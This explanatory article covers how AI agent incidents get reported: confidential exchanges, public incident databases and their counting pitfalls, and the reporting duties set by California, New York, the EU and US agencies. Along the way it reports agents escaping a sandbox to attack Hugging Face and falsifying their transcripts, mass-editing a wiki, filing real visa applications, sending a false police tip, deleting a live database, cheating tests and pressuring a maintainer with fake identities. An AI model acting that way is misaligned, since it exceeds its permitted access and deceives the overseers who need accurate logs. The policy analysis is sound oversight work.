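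MITRE seems never to have published how many reports it received, so outsiders can't tell whether companies used the scheme. Use may have been limited, since the Linux Foundation stated in its August 2026 announcement that no broadly adopted framework existed for confidentially sharing AI failures. The foundation was promoting a new framework and had an incentive to take that view, but the statement would have been hard to defend if companies had been using MITRE's exchange heavily.

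The length of MITRE's form, which Longpre and colleagues audited, may have discouraged people from reporting. Companies may also have had little to gain, since MITRE could offer them no immunity either. SAFE's nine categories of evidence are even more demanding. Its only addition that might change companies' behaviour is the commitment to report by a deadline. If a member's lawyers wanted to wait, its security staff could point to that commitment.

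### Alder, Birch and Cedar as members

Under the current draft, an agent's own alert could not enter SAFE directly, because the participants are organisations and researchers. The alert could still lead to a report if Alder's agent tells the engineer, she checks the log lines, and Alder sends the report under its own name. The agent could draft the report, since most of the required details are already in its harness. The recipient should keep the agent's original alert with the company's version to see what Alder added or left out.

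Suppose all three companies have joined, and the engineer calls Birch and Cedar at noon on a Friday. Cedar cancels the key that afternoon. Under the draft's deadlines, any Birch customers whose data the agent exposed should be notified by noon on Monday, and SAFE should have Birch's first report by the following Thursday. Birch can't excuse itself by explaining that the agent believed it had permission.

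Alder may also have to report, because it supplied the tool. SAFE would then hold accounts from two companies with different interests, each with its own record of the same night. If the request numbers in the two records match, the recipient has better confirmation than any hotline could get. Birch's log may also show where the agent found the key.

If Birch hasn't joined, SAFE can pass on Alder's report but has no more authority than Greenblatt to ask for the agent log. Alder may not be a member either. To join, a small company with a bug to fix would have to apply, wait for the Linux Foundation to vet it, and promise to meet the same deadlines as Nvidia if one of its own agents misbehaved. The engineer might reasonably make two phone calls and do nothing more. The event would then never reach SAFE, and other makers of file-transfer tools would not learn to check whether a key belongs to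 the customer presenting it.

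## Public databases that editors build from published sources

Some AI incidents become public through newspapers, court filings or company announcements. Several groups collect these accounts in free online databases. The groups don't need companies to join a scheme or hand over logs, but they can record an incident only after someone has published an account of it.

### How a link becomes a record

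The AI Incident Database encourages people to submit an event even when they aren't sure it qualifies. They fill in a form with the link, title, author, dates and full text of a published source.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the tests that editors apply. The source must describe a specific event involving an identifiable AI system and give adequate evidence of harm or near harm. The harm must also be unlikely to have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A paper that demonstrates a weakness in a model doesn't describe such an event, so editors file it as an "issue" instead of an incident.

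Near harm is a narrower category than near miss, because something outside the AI system must have prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that usually isn't near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

If the source passes, the editor searches the existing records for the same event. In this database, a "report" is a published document, and an "incident" is the editors' short account of what several documents describe. The editor adds a second newspaper's article to the existing incident as another report, and does the same for a later lawsuit or fine.

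For a new incident, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and lists the developer, the organisation that used the system, and whoever was harmed. Words such as "reportedly" mark anything the sources allege but don't establish. In August 2026, for example, an Australian broadcaster reported that software for transcribing appointments had made up an entry in a patient's medical record saying she took illegal drugs. By 21 September the front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed the story as incident 1695, with "Reportedly" in the title.

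Classification is a separate step. Under a CSET scheme, two annotators independently label an incident, a colleague reviews their labels, and someone spot-checks a random selection, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. A newer tool uses language models to label the records, but its developers acknowledge on the database's website that it still misclassifies some.

On 21 September 2026, the newest incident in the AI Incident Database was number 1697, and the newest report was number 7977. The actual totals are probably a little lower, because editors retire the numbers of duplicates. Two years earlier the database held more than 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Some of the growth comes from old events, such as the case of a Kansas police lieutenant, which a local television station covered in October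 2022 and the editors added in September 2026.

### The OECD's machine-sorted monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automates nearly all of this work. It starts from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events.

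The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common classification. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard. Another model reads three articles from different outlets and writes the title, the summary and labels such as the country and the kind of harm. It also checks whether the new event belongs with any of the ten most similar events already in AIM.

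This method produces far more records. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for AIM, compared with 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database.

The OECD doesn't verify the news stories and seems not to have published an error rate for its sorting. It acknowledges that its software, which adds articles to an event for four days, is likely to misfile later ones as a separate event. A lawsuit filed a month after an accident could therefore become a second incident in AIM, whereas the AI Incident Database would attach it to the first. The OECD also gives inconsistent figures for AIM's output, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one part of its description and 30 in another.

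Some entries aren't events in the ordinary sense. For example, *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents*, in the OECD's AIM, covers news about academic research. The model labelled it a hazard because agents without safeguards could plausibly cause harm. Editors of the AI Incident Database would call it an issue.

Researchers who use AIM have to clean it first. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined AIM with the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another hand-edited collection. The researchers had a language model recheck every AIM event that neither of the other two covered and drop hazards, ordinary malware and general computer failures. They then merged duplicates, but kept records separate when they were unsure whether they matched, because a wrong merge erases an incident.

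*RiskNet* (2026), a similar project that sorts AI news by machine, gives a rough idea of how often such software makes mistakes. In a test on articles with known answers, it found 76% of the articles about AI risk events, and about 90% of the articles it accepted were really about such events. AIM uses different models and instructions, so its figures could be better or worse.

The labels can also mislead, and the two databases can give very different impressions of whether AI harms workers. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both in August 2024 for incidents that affected workers. AIM had labelled 600 American incidents this way, but 35% of them were only future threats. Many came from the entertainment industry, because the Hollywood strikes had received so much coverage. Ledford had to search the AI Incident Database by keyword and read the results,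 which left 57 incidents.

### Three collections about agents

General databases rarely record what an agent could access or why it acted. Three newer collections cover only agents, and each has its own rule for what to include.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The June 2026 copy lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. A Claude model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

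Twenty-five of the 44 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. METR found none in which an agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. The attack on Hugging Face began the following month, and its transcripts do contain entries the agents falsified.

METR took 18 of the incidents in its catalogue from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 cases of successful cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's share may be large only because the company describes its models' misbehaviour in more detail. Companies shared the last two incidents anonymously, so the catalogue is a partial exception to the rule that a source must be public.

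The other two collections, Enkrypt AI's Agent Incident Registry and Manifold Security's Agent Incident Ledger, come from vendors of AI security products. Alarming numbers could help these vendors find customers, so their rules for selecting incidents deserve scrutiny.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Agent Incident Registry* how they built Enkrypt AI's collection. They searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each with a link that a curator had opened and a sentence quoted from the source. They set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a source for them. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the review doesn't show whether two people working independently would have chosen the same labels.

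The registry marks harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence. It counts a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out a user's data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because no customer was harmed.

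Only 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, involve realised harm. Of the 285 records that came from researchers' demonstrations or disclosed weaknesses, five do. Separating realised harm from other records works against Enkrypt AI's commercial interest, because a vendor could exaggerate the danger by counting all 487 as harmful.

Manifold's ledger covers only publicly reported harm that the operator hadn't intended. Its 59 incidents since July 2025 had a median of 70 days from first action to disclosure. Lonas, the Trulioo executive, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". Companies had also left 92% of the core details about the agents' set-up at least partly undisclosed.

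According to Manifold, a security control caught 11 of the incidents, eight came to light through an outside report, and no company published the agent's action log. When a control stops an agent early, the company has nothing it must disclose, so the ledger is missing most of these cases. The count of 11 therefore doesn't show that security controls seldom work.

The median delay is probably too low, because the ledger doesn't yet include incidents that companies are slow to disclose. Suppose ten incidents begin in each of the 15 months from July 2025 to September 2026, and companies disclose half of each month's incidents after one month and half after ten. By the end of October 2026, the ledger would include all 75 quick disclosures but only the 30 slow ones for incidents that began by December 2025. It would show 71% of incidents disclosed within a month, when the true figure is 50%.

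| Collection | How an event gets in | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone submits a published source and an editor reviews it | Numbers up to 1697 (September 2026) |
| AIM | Software selects it from the news | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (early 2026) |
| METR's catalogue | METR picks it from its own tests, public documents or companies' anonymous accounts | 44 (June 2026) |
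| Agent Incident Registry | A curator finds or receives a source and quotes it | 487 (September 2026) |
| Agent Incident Ledger | Manifold selects it from public reports | 59 (October 2026) |

### What a published source proves

Enkrypt AI calls its entries "verified agent incidents", meaning that a curator opened a source and found a sentence in it that describes the event. Kumar and colleagues say they didn't reproduce or prove the events. Atherton and McGregor likewise describe the AI Incident Database as a record of "publicly documented allegations".

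Checking a report against its published source is a much weaker check than comparing a claim with an agent's log, but any reader can do it in a minute without asking a company for access. It also stops the simplest kind of false report, because someone who invents an incident has no source to link to unless they publish the invention first.

These databases miss whatever nobody publishes, including most near misses and any misbehaviour by an agent that a company finds and corrects in private. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that every account in the three public collections it used came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, never from a child. Events that only an agent has seen are missing for a similar reason, because nobody publishes the agent's account.

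The rule also lets in false claims that many outlets repeat. Suppose a news agency wrongly reports that an agent stole a hospital's records, and thirty newspapers reprint the story. AIM's models would probably classify all thirty articles the same way, although only one reporter had looked into the matter. Counting them separately is the same mistake as counting fifty copies of one agent as fifty witnesses. The three articles behind the summary could also all carry the agency's text.

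Editors who have time can choose better sources and correct their records. Atherton and McGregor tell them to prefer court filings and official reports, and to avoid articles that repeat other coverage without new reporting. If later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved, the editors should revise or remove the record. AIM writes its summary when it adds the event, so a correction published a week later might leave the summary unchanged and create a second record.

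### What a count of incidents can show

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a rising incident count can reflect any combination of more reporting, wider use of AI, and more frequent harm per use. The count can therefore rise even when each use is no more likely to cause harm than before.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents carry out | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Chance that a task causes harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
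| Harmful events | 100 | 150 |
| Share of those that somebody publishes | 5% | 10% |
| Records in the database | 5 | 15 |

The number of records triples although each task is half as risky as before. Total harm still rises by 50%, because agents do three times as much work. Mengesha and colleagues would call this trend "mitigating", meaning that exposure grows while the harm per use falls. An incident database doesn't contain the figures for use and harm that an analyst needs to see this trend.

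One record can also cover one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their software estimated that the 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six were about individual people and three about safety tests, so nearly all of that estimate must come from the other three, which described many users.

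Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded cases as a lower bound on actual harm. That is reasonable as long as the records are true and no event is counted twice, but AIM may double-count events fairly often.

A few prolific sources can shift a database's percentages. In the Agent Incident Registry, 336 records concern generative AI systems that acted as agents, and 81 of them, or 24%, involve realised harm. The website that supplied the most records accounted for 75 of these records, none with realised harm. When Kumar and colleagues removed it, the share rose to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, the share was 40%, though none of these figures is an estimate of how often agents cause harm.

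Comparisons over time have similar problems. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts AIM's records into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. This is a sound way to study what journalists write about, but privacy's share, for example, could fall just because child safety got more coverage.

Counts are better at showing that a kind of failure exists than at showing how often it happens. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker tries to mislead an agent. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, such as the deleted database at Replit. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone would miss this type of failure.

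### Whether an agent can submit

None of the five collections appears to have a rule about submissions from AI agents. AIM doesn't yet take submissions from anyone, though the OECD is developing an open process. METR and Manifold select their own entries. The AI Incident Database and the Agent Incident Registry have open web forms, and an agent with a browser could probably complete either.

People already use AI to find sources for these databases. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to remove tracking tags from links, such as the tag for visitors who arrive from ChatGPT. They also require editors to open every source themselves instead of trusting a date or quotation from an AI system. Those rules suit an AI agent that submits links, since the editor would check its work like anyone else's.

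A flood of submissions would still be a problem for the registry, because its curators remove duplicates by hand. Enkrypt AI's *Submit an incident* (2026) limits each network to one submission a minute, but that allows 1,440 a day, about three times the number of records in the registry.

Neither database would accept an agent's own observation as evidence, so an agent can only help by researching incidents. It could try to get round this by posting its account on social media and submitting the link. Atherton and McGregor allow a firsthand post as a last resort, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. They don't discuss whether an agent's post would count as firsthand. Accepting such posts without corroboration would remove most of the source requirement's protection.

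### Alder's event before and after publication

On the night Alder's agent reads the log, the engineer has nothing to submit because no public source exists. She could create one by writing a blog post that named Birch and Cedar, but Cedar's key would still work when strangers read the post. Requiring a public source encourages her to publish first, which is the reverse of coordinated disclosure. She should call Cedar first and submit to the databases later.

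Suppose Cedar cancels the key and, three weeks after the event, posts a notice to its customers that names Birch. A trade website covers the notice, and two other sites rewrite its article. Someone at Alder, or its agent, could now submit the notice to the AI Incident Database. The editors would probably create one incident, based on Cedar's notice, with the trade article as a second report. They would name Birch as the organisation that used the agent and leave out the model's developer, because they aren't allowed to guess who it is.

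AIM would work from the three articles and might well merge them into one incident. If a national newspaper reported the same story a week later, AIM could list that report as another incident.

Enkrypt AI would probably classify the event as a safety failure, since no attacker was involved. It would mark the harm as realised only if Cedar's notice described a consequence. If Manifold treated the notice as the disclosure, it would record a 21-day delay, far below its median, even though Birch itself had disclosed nothing.

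Manifold's ledger and METR's catalogue both cover agents that go against what their operator or user intended. If Birch's managers had told the agent to take the files, the event would be more serious, but it would fit neither collection, because the agent would have followed its instructions.

None of the entries would explain how the agent got the key, because Cedar doesn't know and Birch hasn't published its log. But another maker of file-transfer tools could read them and test whether its own product accepts one customer's key from a different customer.

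## Reports that developers owe to governments

A government can require a company to report an incident that nobody has published. California has done so since 1 January 2026, New York will follow a year later, and the European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. These laws mostly apply to the companies that develop AI models, and they keep most of what those companies report from the public.

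### What developers have to report

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident".

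- Someone copies, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, in which the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
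- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Only the fourth covers an event that has not yet caused harm. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million, but only if its yearly revenue is above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but this law sets no fine for them if they don't.

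New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

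Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

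A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines to define "undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disrupted infrastructure. The high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 should have little effect until then.

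| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 55 and the Code | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same | Developers of models with systemic risk | Makers of high-risk systems |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office | National authorities |
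| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| What the public gets | A yearly summary from 2027 | A yearly summary from 2028 | No regular publication | No regular publication |

Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California's legislators and governor may see them, but parts that a company calls trade secrets may be blacked out (CalMatters, 2025). The public gets a yearly summary without names, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first for 1 January 2027. Few companies train models this large, so if the summary describes only one incident, readers may guess which company it involved.

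### Reports from the public, employees and agents

Both state laws also let members of the public report incidents. California's channel is already open, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where anyone can report confidentially. The law requires the form to cover the date, a short description, whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of its model, and why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. People outside the company often can't answer the last two. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may leave the public's unread, and the law doesn't require it to reply to the sender.

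California's SB 53 protects some employees who report risks, while the RAISE Act has no section on employees. SB 53 covers those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports and gives the reporter monthly updates on the investigation. Employees with other duties have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

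In the EU, any person or company may complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, but this is different from reporting an incident. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. They also found no clear link between the incident rules and the confidential tool the Commission has been building for whistleblowers.

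None of these laws provides for reports from AI agents. California's portal is for developers and "a member of the public", and SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for "a natural person" to contact them. An agent that can operate a browser might be able to submit a report through the portal, but the office would be free to ignore it.

An agent's report inside its own company could have more effect, because it might start the countdown to the developer's reporting deadline. If a model tells the developer's staff that another agent has escaped, the developer can hardly claim later that it hadn't discovered the escape. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to make such reports. The laws don't settle whether a warning counts as discovery if it sits in a log that no person reads.

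### Why California got no report of the Hugging Face attack

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, according to Mission Local. Many people had assumed that SB 53 was meant for events like this.

He was clearly right about the first three kinds of incident. Nobody died or was injured, and no one has suggested damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth kind is less clear. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception, and only in tests designed to bring it out. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, and some of its agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the sort of safety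 evaluation OpenAI was running.

One could therefore argue that OpenAI should have reported, but the deception must also target the developer's controls or monitoring and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials aimed at the automatic scorer. The developer also judges first whether its own model's behaviour meets this test, and it has a strong incentive to decide that the behaviour doesn't.

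Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Since the attack, OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services said SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should exclude this incident.

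Newsom's spokesperson answered that California designed SB 53 to be updated. The law requires a yearly review only of its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so the legislature would have to revisit the definition of a critical safety incident on its own initiative.

New York's law would not have required a report of an event like this one either, because New York copied California's definition. When an incident does meet the definition, developers have 72 hours to report it in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

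OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The attack fits the Code of Practice's category for serious cybersecurity breaches much more easily than anything in SB 53, because that category includes cyberattacks and doesn't require injuries.

### The wiki that OpenAI kept quiet about

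In September 2026, researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language forum about coding. The agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits there, and their activity went back to mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known for weeks and stayed silent while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

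OpenAI replied that it had considered the event a case of misalignment, in which a model behaves differently from how its developer intended. It had already described similar cases in its research publications and saw no need to announce another. It had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it the day after making the connection.

The people who ran the wiki had a damaged website whichever label OpenAI chose, but the label determined who heard about it. Labels will probably have the same effect in future cases, because an agent writing where it shouldn't is both a research finding and a problem for someone else.

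Mission Local points out that SB 53 didn't cover the wiki incident either. It's less clear whether EU rules did. If anyone can edit the wiki, the agents may not have broken into anything, and a regulator could reasonably decide that the damage to one forum was not serious harm to property. OpenAI may well have had no legal duty anywhere to report the incident. The researchers could find the activity because the edits were on the open internet, which won't be true of most incidents.

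In the same statement, OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that shows up in training, testing or use. It promised to share a framework in the following weeks. A company that writes its own disclosure rules can make exceptions to them, so the framework will be more useful if somebody else can enforce it.

California's SB 53 may offer a way to enforce OpenAI's disclosure rules. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. If OpenAI put its disclosure rules in that framework, the state could arguably fine it for breaking them. But OpenAI's lawyers would then want it to promise as little as possible.

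### The visa applications and a false police tip

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic itself reported to the government and disclosed publicly in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

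No state law required Anthropic to report the applications, since they hurt nobody, and they don't seem to meet the EU's definition of a serious incident either. The report is therefore evidence that a company will sometimes voluntarily report an embarrassing event, at least when it involves a government department that could find the applications in its own files.

Another of Anthropic's October disclosures shows that reporting deadlines can fail to cover the main delay, in this case the time before the developer noticed the incident. On 18 July a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Anthropic didn't notice for 72 days and then told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

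If such a tip had been a reportable incident, a company that took 72 days to notice it could lawfully have reported it as late as day 87 under California's 15-day deadline, or day 75 under New York's three-day deadline. The shorter deadline cuts only 12 days from the 87. To cut more, a law would have to require developers to check their logs within a set time, and neither state's law does.

### What Washington asked for in October

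Hoefer reports that the White House's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosures by demanding that developers report incidents with their models at once and quickly repair any damage. At its first formal meeting a few days later, Hoefer reports, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report such incidents to the federal government. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored the demand.

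The day after Michael's assignment became public, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten practices for handling incidents when companies train and test advanced agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the document uses "super intelligence" instead of the usual "AI" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to do so.

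The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's summary, gives examples such as contacting outsiders or making payments without permission. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which an attacker targets a computer system, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself. The definition doesn't require that the event cause harm, or even that anyone outside the company notice it.

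This covers what the state laws miss. The Hugging Face attack and the wiki edits both seem to qualify, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications do too. An operator could still dispute whether 20 unprocessed forms were "significant".

The word "uninstructed" narrows what counts as a control incident. If an outsider plants an instruction and the agent follows it, the agencies regard the action as instructed and don't count it. This makes sense for researchers, since a model that follows instructions from a malicious web page needs a different repair from one that acts without instructions. It makes less sense for deciding whom to warn, because the victim loses the same files either way.

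A *control near-miss* is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. People who think in terms of harm will use the term differently. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. In one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no harm. The article calls this a near miss, but under the American definition it would probably be a full control incident, because the agents had already gone outside their task. Anyone who pools British and American reports will have to reconcile the definitions before counting them.

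Three of the ten practices concern reporting. Operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including the owners of systems it only passed through to reach its target. They should meet any legal duty to report to the government, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. They should also tell the public where appropriate and, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, as early as feasible.

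The agencies give good advice on evidence. They recommend keeping logs that agents can't alter and having people verify the key facts. They also recommend cross-checking with models from outside the family that caused the incident, because models from the same family may share the same blind spots.

The TechRadar article criticises the document for addressing the laboratories and leaving out their victims. Its author is an executive at Mitiga, which sells security services to companies in the victims' position. By the article's count, four companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or testing an advanced agent at the time. The criticism is partly unfair because, under the practices, laboratories should notify victims. But the document gives victims little advice on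 which records to keep or how to recognise an agent in their systems.

All of these practices are voluntary, but the law firm expects courts, insurers and customers to use them to judge whether a company behaved reasonably. NIST is also planning a longer revision of its general guidance on incidents, possibly with a separate part on AI systems that cause harm without an attacker, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

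Two bills in Congress would make some incident reports compulsory, though neither appears to have become law. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A forum post about it, *Congress moves at tech pace*, counts four triggers, three of which require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception aimed at the developer's controls, and loss of control of a model. The post's author, who isn't a lawyer, reads "loss of control" as covering any escape from a test environment. On that reading, the Hugging Face attack would have been reportable, and so would many smaller escapes. The second bill, in the Senate, would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

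### Whether someone independent should investigate

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. Several would close gaps that the year's events exposed, for example by covering near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. The most ambitious would require an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. Even the EU, which did hear from OpenAI, doesn't require such investigations or require developers to share what they learn with each other.

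Mission Local reports that OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack on the condition that they not examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May. Nobody outside the company can say what its managers knew in the following weeks, which is probably what a regulator would most want to find out.

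Independent investigators need expertise, secure access and a lot of time, and a rule that only the largest laboratories could afford to follow would hurt smaller ones. Eurasia Review's article raises the cost problem and suggests common templates and shared facilities. GovAI proposes reserving investigations for serious cases. That seems right, but the definition of "serious" would then matter as much as SB 53's threshold does now.

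A second difficulty is legal risk, which SAFE's members would also face. Hoefer points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records requests but doesn't stop the state from using one against the company that sent it. In its summary, the law firm advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct their investigations so that they can keep the results out of court. Companies that take this advice may have much less to share with NIST.

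GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours for candid, early reports. A cautious way to start would be to waive the fine when a developer reports promptly.

### Open models and groups of agents

The reporting duties work only if the developer can see what its model does. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer usually can't see how these copies are used, so it has nothing to report. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties along the whole supply chain, including the companies that build agents from these models and those that run them.

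Matias and Zhang also object to defining the law's scope by computing power, because small models are becoming more capable. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang would rather base the scope on how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

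California's SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then need further legislation, but that for now the state wants to avoid burdening those companies. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with smaller models. One advantage of the computing threshold is that a company can tell in advance whether the law applies to it. An agent's independence would be much harder to measure, and a small firm might need a lawyer to find out whether the law covers its customer service agent.

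Extending the duty to operators would add thousands of companies, some of which would have a reason not to report. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some parties an incentive to avoid reporting. They suggest making reports easier to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that in some incidents no single system is at fault. They describe pricing programs at German petrol stations that raised prices by reacting to one another, without any agreement between the sellers. The draft guidelines on Article 73 assume that one system causes one incident at one time. If each maker examines its own product and finds it working as designed, none of them reports the incident.

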